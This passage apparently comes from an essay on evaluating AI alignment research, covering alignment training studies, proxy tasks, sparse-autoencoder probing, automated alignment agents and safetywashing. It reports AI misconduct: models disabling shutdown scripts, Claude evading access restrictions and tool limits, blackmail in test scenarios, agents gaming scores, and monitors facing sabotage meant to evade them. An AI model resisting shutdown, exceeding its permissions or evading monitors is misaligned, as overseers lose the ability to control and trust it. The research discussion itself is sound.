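An earlier review, *Achieving successful community engagement* (De Weger, Van Vooren and colleagues, 2018), defines a mechanism as people's response to what a programme offers, not the offer itself. This settles many cases. For example, "the developer received a training method" describes a resource, while "managers stopped trusting their test scores" describes a mechanism. Mayne complained about the word "mechanism" too. His practice of writing down what each link assumes avoids some of the trouble, because an evaluator can state and check an assumption without first deciding which of the three categories it belongs to.

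Weak sampling is harder to fix with better definitions. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, 2023) examined 166 studies. Almost all used interviews, and about a third used nothing else. Of the 111 that chose their interviewees deliberately, only six did so for theoretical reasons. For the two invented companies, choosing on theoretical grounds would mean interviewing managers with and without a promised launch date, because the theory predicts that the two groups will respond differently. In a third of the studies that used interviews, the only interviewees were people involved in running the programme. The equivalent mistake in alignment would be to interview the researchers who invented a method but nobody who had to decide whether to use it.

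Nielsen and Lemire (2025), in *Nothing as practical as an analytical strategy in realist evaluation*, point out that evaluators often also lack an analytical strategy, a stated procedure for getting from transcripts and records to a configuration. Without one, readers can't tell whether someone else with the same 40 interviews would have reached the same explanation.

The RAMESES II project responded to problems like these. Greenhalgh, Wong, Pawson and others planned to recruit a panel of 35 people, including evaluators, policymakers and patient advocates, to agree on standards for doing and reporting realist evaluations. Panel members would rate each proposed item from 1 to 7 and discuss the ones they disagreed on. The project published its reporting standards in 2016, along with training materials.

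A funder can hold evaluators to the standards, but the standards haven't eliminated the problems. Of the 166 studies that Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo examined, 112 came out between 2017 and 2020. Some of those evaluators had probably collected their data before the standards existed, so we can't tell from the figures how much the standards helped.

### Explaining any result by adding a context

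A more fundamental objection is that a realist evaluator can never be wrong, because the context can be used to explain any success or failure of a method. Two less encouraging findings about alignment training can be used to test this objection.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where some of the training also failed to carry over. Lindsey was writing seven months later at the same company, so it would be a mistake to treat the success of the advice examples as typical.

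The other finding comes from an experiment that used stories about AIs to train models. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the constitution, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose to behave well. They trained another copy on documents in which the AIs behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same mathematics and coding training, but no safety training.

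The copy trained on good behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On most tests in realistic conversations, it scored about the same as the copy trained on bad behaviour. In tasks where the model could act, such as coding problems it could solve only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

A realist evaluator who believes in the stories can easily explain the disagreement away. The two companies used different models, different documents, different later training and different tests. Any one of these four differences, or any combination of them, could be the context that matters, which makes 15 possible explanations. Each sounds reasonable, but no evidence supports any of them yet.

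One of these explanations, that the stories work only if safety training follows, already looks weak, though not impossible. Kutasov and colleagues saw blackmail fall from over 60% to 25% after training on constitutional documents and stories, before the main round of safety training began. Only a small part of the ordinary training in between concerned safety.

The difference in tests looks more promising. Both companies used a version of the blackmail scenario, and OpenAI's model also did better on it after reading about well-behaved AIs. But the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the copy that had read neither. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. That explanation is close to the test-recognition configuration, and it counts against the view that the moral of the stories caused the improvement.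 OpenAI also recommends that future studies check whether such training makes models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved.

Testing the remaining explanations requires new predictions. Someone who thinks that OpenAI's long training in mathematics and coding washed out the effect should predict that the same training would also wash out Anthropic's effect, and say by how much. If the blackmail rate is still 19% after that training, the explanation fails.

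A prediction is valuable because it commits the evaluator in advance. The experiment with names and realistic tasks could produce four broad patterns: training helps everywhere, only under the name Claude, only in obvious tests, or only when both conditions hold. Suppose that, before the experiment, an evaluator gives the first pattern a probability of 80% and divides the remaining 20% equally among the other three. A rival who is ready to explain any result has in effect given each pattern 25%. If the first pattern appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.25 = 3.2, and someone who started with even odds between the two theories should now give the evaluator's a probability of 76%. If any other pattern appears, that probability should fall to 21%.

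She may still learn from a failure by adding a context, but the revised configuration is a new theory, and she needs fresh evidence before claiming that it works. The charge is therefore fair for many realist evaluations, especially those that stop after one round of interviews, but it doesn't apply to one that repeats the cycle with predictions written down.

### Contexts nobody has seen yet

Some contexts are new but can be studied now. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects. In each case, the model was trying to finish a task and something was in the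 way, which is unlike a dramatic story about blackmail.

One might reasonably predict that training on ethical dilemmas does little for such cases, because the model may not see an obstacle as an ethical question. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Researchers could test the prediction by giving ordinary tasks with obstacles to models trained with and without the advice examples. Anthropic's list of cases isn't enough to test the prediction, because it doesn't show how often Claude met similar obstacles and respected them.

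In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it chose to. In his framing, the developer of a far more capable model has to control its motivations well enough that it doesn't go rogue in these contexts. A realist evaluation can't show whether a training method achieves this, because it can only compare contexts that someone has observed, and no one has observed how any kind of training performs on dangerous inputs.

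In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how their methods work at larger scales.

A run of correct predictions would help, but less than it might seem. Suppose a configuration correctly predicts the behaviour of five new models in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* attempts as

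(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = 6/7 ≈ 86%.

The formula assumes that the sixth model is the same kind of case as the first five. That assumption is in doubt if the sixth could escape human control and the first five could not. TASO notes that realists in any case avoid predicting the probability of an outcome, because they think human behaviour is only partly predictable.

The evaluator can name the conditions that a configuration depends on and that a more capable model might remove. One candidate, from *Returning to ARC*, an essay on research priorities, is that humans can recognise malicious behaviour when somebody points it out. According to the essay, even people who are optimistic about monitoring models and improving their training typically expect these methods to break down at some point, when humans can no longer do this. The essay adds that different methods may well fail together.

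The advice training seems to depend on such a condition, since someone has to tell good advice from bad before training a model on it. That was easy enough for Sonnet 4. Every year, an evaluator could ask experts to pick out flawed responses that researchers planted in the newest training data. If the experts start to miss them, she should stop relying on the older results, even if the honeypot scores are still close to zero.

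## Running experiments on the intermediate links

Researchers can run small experiments on many of the links before the last one in a causal chain. For example, they can test one assumption by planting flawed responses in training data to see whether experts notice them. A good experiment is usually better evidence than an interview or a memo, although its results may not carry over to more capable models.

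### Choosing a proxy task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its approach to this problem in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team starts from its real goal, which it calls a "North Star", and then looks for a *proxy task*, a measurable task that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had made progress towards the goal, and if it wouldn't, they need a different task.

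Researchers can also ask what they would learn from a failure. They are often drawn to tasks where success would encourage them but failure would prove nothing, so the results can't count against the agenda.

The hypothetical Toronto team's real goal is to catch sabotage by a future model that is trying to hide it. The team could test its monitor on agents that write "I will now disable the safeguards" before doing so, but success should persuade nobody, since a keyword search would also catch them. A better test would use agents that know how the monitor works and are told to get past it. If the monitor caught most of those, a sceptic would have to take it more seriously, and if it caught few, the team would have to worry.

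DeepMind's team, for example, wanted to know how to tell a scheming model from one that misbehaves for a harmless reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was struggling to reconcile two instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time.

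This was a good proxy because a developer will need to answer the same question about a more dangerous model. But the answer here is about Gemini. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### Making the experiment hard to pass by accident

A score needs a baseline, a simple method to compare it with. If the Toronto monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage and an ordinary model told to "look for anything suspicious" catches 88%, the research has added two percentage points on that task. Researchers can easily bias this comparison by accident, because they spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon on the baseline.

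The team also needs held-out tests, which it does not use while building the monitor. New kinds of sabotage make a much better test than new examples of familiar kinds, because the next model's sabotage will probably differ from the last one's. A held-out test also becomes less reliable as the team uses it to choose between monitors. Suppose the team builds 20 versions of the monitor, each of which would catch 80% of attempts in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 held-out attempts. Each score will typically be off by about four points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck. The team should report the chosen monitor's score on a fresh test that played no part in the choice.

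Researchers can test methods for finding hidden faults by planting a fault themselves. DeepMind's team praises an experiment in which one group trained a secret goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. Whoever plants the fault knows the right answer, which is rarely true of anyone studying a real model. Some of the models should have no fault, so that the test also measures false alarms. A team told that five of ten models have a planted fault would have only a 1 in 252 chance of identifying all five by guessing.

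A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, though. In the secret-goal experiment, the investigators had a collection of training documents, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so they could make much of their progress with an elaborate text search. Investigators would not have such a collection for a model that had developed a bad goal by itself.

Before running an experiment, the team should write down what it expects to find, what result would change its mind, and when it will stop. The history of sparse autoencoders shows why. For about a year, many interpretability researchers improved a metric without knowing what a better score would let them do.

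### The hopes for sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A single number usually has no recognisable meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a combination of "features", with only a few active at a time. They hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as a question mark or a threat of violence.

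If *x* is the list of activations, the SAE gives each feature a strength *fᵢ* and rebuilds an approximation of *x* by adding up the features' directions *dᵢ*:

*x̂* = *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + …

Here *b* is a constant. In one common version, training tries to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (the number of features with *fᵢ* above zero).

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, which measures how much of its input the SAE loses, and the second penalises it for using many features. λ sets the trade-off between them. The formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features or use them. DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2.

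Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects about twenty arguments for how understanding a model's internals might reduce existential risk. For example, auditors might detect deception before a company releases a model, researchers might find out why a model gave a bad answer, and regulators might write better rules. Competing developers might also trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. In one entry, Nanda questions whether understanding a black box needs a theory of impact at all. He wrote the list in one to three hours and called it scattered and early-stage. A small discussion group later rated the entries and put general help for other alignment research first.

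A long list can make an agenda look well supported even if each entry is weak. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël went through nearly all the entries on interpretability's list. His most practical complaint was that there was probably a better way to reach almost any goal on the list without interpretability. For example, people audited models by talking to them, and researchers noticed strange behaviour before explaining it. He also criticised the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger, because a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising dangerous weapons.

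Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that he saw interpretability as a bet on creating new tools that other alignment methods could use. He didn't usually try to work out how that day's experiments would lead to a safer world. But he wanted to apply interpretability to practical tasks, partly because researchers who had misunderstood a model would fail at them. Charbel-Raphaël later wrote that some of his claims were now wrong, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the main reason he had become more hopeful.

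### From reconstruction error to a real task

By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. The team judged new designs largely by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In the 2025 account, the team calls this approach a tactical error. An SAE with no reconstruction error would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and the team could not say how useful a small improvement was. By the team's own criterion, reconstruction error was a poor proxy, because reducing it would have given the researchers little evidence about whether they were closer to understanding a model.

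In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda, Shah and other members of the team reported a harder test. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day be useful for ambitious goals, SAEs should already make something possible that was difficult without them. They chose the task of detecting from a model's activations whether a user intended harm.

The baseline was a *linear probe*, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. The SAE probes could use only a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues predicted that the linear probe would do at least as well as the SAE probes on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

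The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Another 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single SAE feature could not learn the training examples. Probes with about 20 features learned them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. This was the opposite of the prediction. Extra training on chat conversations helped the SAEs but closed only about half the gap.

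Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, to see how much information the SAE had lost. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
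| Loss from using the reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same loss after extra training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A researcher who had tested only familiar kinds of prompt would have seen a loss of 0.0018 and called the reconstruction excellent. On unfamiliar prompts, the loss was 0.048, which means the probe put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with about one in a thousand before.

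The SAEs did help the researchers find one flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and a feature for question marks separated the two groups so well that the researchers noticed. They fixed the data, which probably also helped the linear probe win.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as guessing whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They measured whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of five standard methods improved the results. The probes brought no advantage, even with very little data or many wrong labels.

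Several results looked promising until Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. For example, when they let SAE probes combine information from a whole passage, the share of tasks on which the probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the baseline the same ability, that share fell to 8.7%. They also found no significant gain from newer SAE designs, even though these had better reconstruction scores. A team that spent 2024 improving those scores would not have been making progress toward better probes.

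Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool. By December the team had moved from aiming to reverse-engineer whole models to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers try simple methods first and measure progress on proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's companion article lists new theories of change that do not need a complete explanation of a model. One is to work out whether a model that planted a security hole was scheming or confused. Another is to support other safety work, for example by suppressing evaluation awareness, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. The team says SAEs did no better there than simpler steering.

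### What the results refuted, and what they left untested

The experiments refuted the specific prediction that sparse probes built from early-2025 SAEs would handle unfamiliar examples of harmful intent better than linear probes would. Kantamneni and colleagues' results also count strongly against treating reconstruction error as a measure of usefulness. Most of Nanda's list was not refuted, but this is little evidence for it, because nobody had tested whether interpretability would help regulators or lead competing developers to trust each other.

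The results are also weak evidence about discovery, which is what many people wanted SAEs for. To train a probe, somebody has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. An SAE might be worse at finding harmful intent than a purpose-built detector but still reveal a problem nobody had thought of. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could uncover the same errors in their data as SAEs, though with more effort.

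One commenter on their work argued that even a perfect SAE might fail such a test. The researchers had used the same layer of the model for every task, and it might have been the wrong layer for some concepts. Other concepts might be combinations of hundreds of features, but the probe could use only a few. Someone who replied accepted that the results matter little to people who only want to discover unknown features. They added that a tool is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts but not the ones people need.

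If the commenter is right, the failure should have changed people's minds only slightly. Suppose an evaluator thinks SAE probes had a 60% chance of failing this test if SAEs are a good route to understanding models, and a 90% chance if they aren't. The failure then lowers her confidence in SAEs from 50% to 40%. Smith and colleagues took a similar view, finding their result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. They decided to change direction because several other groups had also found little benefit on other tasks, and they thought a really important advance should not have been so hard to demonstrate.

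The team could not say why the probes had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, in which case a better SAE wouldn't help. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may have represented accidental patterns just as well as real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Researchers can learn from a proxy task that a method doesn't work yet without learning whether it ever will.

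### Agents that fix what they can measure

Proxy tasks also let researchers automate some alignment research, because a computer can check the answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten problems in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared their results.

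The design guards against many of the mistakes described above. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents' score on each was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if it left any one test unimproved. They rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid a further test from the agents completely, and required each agent to write a description of its method that nobody could change after the results came in.

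For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on the hidden test. The selected methods also mostly reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which is a good reason to use several proxies at once.

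Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, so the agents only had to score above zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, which is a fair reading of the results.

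Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In the five-link chain for the Sonnet 4.5 work, this experiment is evidence for part of L4, the assumption that training makes a system safer rather than just better at passing tests. For ten known problems in small models, the improvements carried over to tests the agents had not optimised for. Chen and colleagues did not test the models in real use or check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment also did not test whether developers would choose a safer method over meeting a launch date, so it provides no evidence for the links about adoption and decisions.

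Another experiment used a model closer to a commercial one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for so little data, but the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit, covering the same ten problems, so the score is weaker evidence for L4 than the hidden tests are. *Teaching Claude Why* gives a reason for caution, because training on cases like its test improved the test score but not the results of a broader audit.

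The larger gap is in problems that nobody can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks where people cannot reliably tell good work from bad. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing safety case with a serious error that neither they nor the humans notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because established tests could settle whether a fix worked. Their success is some evidence that agents will solve other measurable problems, but little evidence about how well agents will do on tasks that people cannot reliably judge. It could do some harm if it led a funder to neglect those tasks.

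### Should basic science need a theory of change?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that anyone can write a theory of change for a major discovery in advance. In his 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël's critique, he asked readers to imagine describing the uses of electricity before anybody knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thought alignment researchers spent too much time working backwards from the outcome they wanted and not enough working forwards from whatever they could learn next. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this argument would excuse any research direction, and that one could be judged only by its particular merits and difficulties.

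Ngo returned to the subject after DeepMind changed its approach in 2025. He argued that asking which project will have the most impact steers people away from major discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He also complained that much of the field had stopped trying to solve misalignment and had settled for small improvements. Shah replied that some people sincerely believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially. He wrote that the vast majority of progress in the world happens incrementally, so anyone who thinks incremental work *could* succeed should generally favour it.

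Both can be right about the history of science, since most progress may be incremental even if the most important discoveries are not. Ngo's examples are also a selected sample, because people remember Galileo and forget the curious people who found nothing. To decide between the two kinds of project, a funder would need to know how often curiosity leads to important discoveries. Suppose an incremental project has a 50% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk, and a fundamental one has a 1% chance of removing 10%. The expected reductions are 0.05% and 0.1%, so the fundamental project is twice as good. If its chance of success is 0.1% instead, it is only a fifth as good, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by reading a proposal.

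The delay between a discovery and its use also matters. A discovery that takes thirty years to become useful might still be important to science, but it won't help with a model that a developer trains next year. People who expect dangerous systems soon therefore have less reason to favor basic research, unless AI greatly shortens the delay.

There is some evidence that interpretability produces benefits nobody planned. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts lists several, including a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that its inventors used to build a better classifier. These examples are good evidence for Potts's claim that interpretability has contributed to progress in AI. They are weaker support for funding it as safety research, because most of them made models more capable, not safer.

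*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, that measuring usefulness displaces work on understanding. It argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then have to outperform methods that skip this step. The research that continues is whatever met that standard, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

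DeepMind's team would answer that a proxy task can measure understanding, for example by having researchers discover a secret goal or predict what a model will do after an intervention. This answers much of the objection, provided that researchers use such tasks. They will be tempted not to, because a detector that beats the baseline by three points is easier to publish than an explanation that predicts something odd. A funder who wants understanding should therefore ask for predictions about cases the researchers haven't examined, and should not reject an explanation merely because a cheaper method detects the same behaviour. The essay's request that pragmatic researchers be honest about which goal they are pursuing is also sensible.

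### Putting a time limit on curiosity

DeepMind's compromise is to let researchers explore freely for a fixed period, then look for a proxy task that would validate what they have found. Researchers should start from a setting that resembles future systems in some important way. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time runs out, researchers should talk to someone outside the project. If they want to continue without a proxy task, they may extend the deadline only once.

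Whether two weeks is sensible depends on how quickly a good idea shows signs of success. Suppose that a good idea has a 20% chance of producing a clear sign in any two-week period. A team that gives up after two periods without one will abandon 0.8², or 64%, of its good ideas, but it can try six ideas in 24 weeks. If each has the same small chance *p* of being good, the expected number of successes is 6 × 0.36 × *p*, or about 2.2*p*, compared with about 0.93*p* if the team spends all 24 weeks on one idea.

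Short limits therefore work well when ideas are plentiful and experiments need few resources, but a two-week rule will end every good project that can't show results before its third month. The team accepts that some areas need longer limits, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic has been unusually successful with a looser approach, in which researchers follow their curiosity and use measurable tasks mainly to check their conclusions at the end.

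For most projects a time limit is still a good compromise, because it forces someone to decide whether to continue. It might have helped with SAEs. DeepMind's team says it learned little about their promise in the first six months after an influential early paper. A deadline might have made the researchers ask sooner what lowering reconstruction error was meant to achieve, though it would not have shown whether SAEs worked. Funders of more fundamental work could set the limit at a year or two, then ask the researchers for a correct prediction they had made from what they learned.

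### When a proxy fails

After a failure, researchers tend to blame the test and critics tend to blame the whole agenda. An evaluator can work through four questions in order:

1. **Could anything have passed?** If no method can do the task, or the data are faulty, the experiment says nothing about the method. Repair or replace the proxy and leave the theory alone.
2. **Should a good version of this method have passed?** Start with what the researchers predicted. If they now think the test was unfair, they need a reason that would have convinced them beforehand. If they have one, change only the proxy, keep a record of the old result, and write down what would count as failure on the new task.
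3. **Which assumption was wrong?** If a good version should have passed, the theory of change has to change. Remove the failed assumption and everything that depended on it.
4. **Is what remains worth the money?** End the project if the remaining theory offers no likely use for which a cheaper method isn't just as good. Also end it if two replacement proxies fail, or if nobody on the team can describe a result that would make them stop.

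The limit of two replacements is arbitrary, but the team should agree on some number before the first failure, because a third proxy will usually seem reasonable to people who have already built two. For fundamental work, the evaluator should count new knowledge as a use in the last question if the researchers can name something they understand now that they didn't before.

SAEs pass the first question, since the linear probe did the task almost perfectly. The second is disputed. The commenter reasonably argued that the test was too harsh, but Smith and colleagues chose the task because they thought it would suit SAEs, and they predicted success. They were therefore right to replace the hope that SAEs would reveal a model's true concepts with the more modest theory that SAEs help people notice things worth investigating. That theory justifies keeping the existing tools and spending much less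 on new ones. A good reason to spend more would be a blind trial in which people searching real models with SAEs found serious faults that people using simpler methods for the same number of hours missed.

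## Counting the ways the research could raise risk

Successful research can do more harm than unsuccessful research because people act on it. Sparse autoencoders disappointed many of the people who worked on them, but a tool that few people use can't do much harm.

*'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) describes an English youth programme that offered mentoring, sport and arts to 13- to 15-year-olds who teachers and social workers thought were at risk. It was meant to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Evaluators compared 27 sites with 27 similar places without the programme, and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among the girls who took part. The sites weren't chosen at random, and many participants dropped out of the study, but the effect stayed large in every analysis. The evaluators concluded that the programme was at best ineffective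 and probably harmful.

They could only guess why, because they hadn't written down a theory of how the programme might do harm and so hadn't collected the data to test one. They later learned that some sites, under pressure to meet recruitment targets, had accepted pupils whom schools sent there instead of to ordinary lessons. Those pupils may have come to feel labelled as deviant.

Most logic models have the same gap. Bonell and colleagues checked 43 plans for evaluating public health programmes in the UK. Fourteen never mentioned harm, and 17 covered it only in the outcomes the programme aimed to improve. Only one included a study of how harm might come about. Checking only the intended outcomes can miss a great deal of harm. Stratil (2024) gives the example of wells that reduced deaths from diarrhoea in Bangladesh but exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful levels of arsenic.

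### A search procedure

An extra row for unwanted effects, the remedy for what Gasper called a lack-frame, helps only if somebody knows what to put in it. The evaluator can go through the chain one link at a time and ask four questions about each. Who else can use this result? What does it make cheaper? What caution does it replace? What work does it displace? For the hypothetical Toronto monitor, her first attempt might look like this:

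| Link | Who else can use it? | What becomes cheaper? | What caution does it replace? | What work does it displace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team publishes the monitor | Anyone training an agent to evade monitors | Finding and fixing an agent's ordinary mistakes | Doubts about whether written reasoning is reliable | Research on monitors that don't need readable reasoning |
| A developer installs it | The product team, to sell longer unattended jobs | Running agents without supervision | Limits on which files agents can change | Engineers' work on those limits |
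| Staff halt agents that set it off | Managers, who can cite the halts as proof of safety | Tolerating an agent that sometimes misbehaves | Reading the agent's work | Finding out why it misbehaved |

Bonell and colleagues suggest three sources of ideas for such a list. The evaluator can think about how people will respond to their targets and incentives, compare the project with similar ones (including some that did harm), and ask people who know the setting. Here, those people would include the developer's product managers as well as its safety staff. The evaluators in *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a plan for a trial of local alcohol health champions, used this approach to fill in a grid of possible harms before they had any results.

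Many of the entries will be trivial, so the evaluator should pick the few that could plausibly cancel the benefit and study those properly. People in AI have argued seriously about four kinds of harm.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

A more capable model may make fewer accidental mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it or its user has harmful goals. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* therefore uses the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring how much a method improves both a safety metric and measures of general capability, such as accuracy on standard tests. A method deserves credit as safety research if it improves safety more than ordinary progress would have.

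Suppose a training method raises the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule from 90% to 95%, and also raises its maths score from 60% to 70%. If other models that score 70% at maths typically complete 94% of tasks without breaking a rule, only one of the five percentage points is an improvement in safety relative to capability.

This test takes little effort, and researchers should run it more often. Chen and colleagues, for example, screened out training methods that made a model less capable, and the same measurements could have revealed gains in capability. But the test covers only changes in the model itself. A method could leave every score unchanged and still turn an unreliable prototype into a product a company can sell.

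Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a similar idea to the safety tests themselves. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a table *B*, with a row for each model, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, *PC₁*, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is

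capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ.

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings have the same order, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
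|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions, which researchers use to study the supervision of superhuman systems | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
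| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get higher "safety" scores and announce progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

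The correlation between calibration and accuracy depends on the measure of calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20%.

A high correlation is evidence that a score would have risen anyway, so research aimed at raising the score may add little. Finding out whether the research made models more capable requires testing a model with and without the method, because a high correlation isn't evidence that it did. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. With only 26 models, a correlation must reach roughly 39% in either direction to be distinguishable from zero by the usual statistical standards.

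The figures are also dated, since they come from models such as Llama-3 70B. Ren and colleagues point out that some older robustness tests may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models before becoming ordinary capability tests. Anyone using a correlation to argue about a current model should recalculate it with current models.

### Reliability that brings deployment forward

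Around 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent human extinction. He gave one out of ten to out-of-distribution robustness, which means keeping a system reliable in situations unlike those it trained on. He expected companies to mostly use progress in this area to deploy more AI sooner. He also thought its researchers rarely think hard about society and human values, so they tend not to see the consequences of the technologies they help build. Separately, he judged the area not very neglected, because companies need robust systems to sell products.

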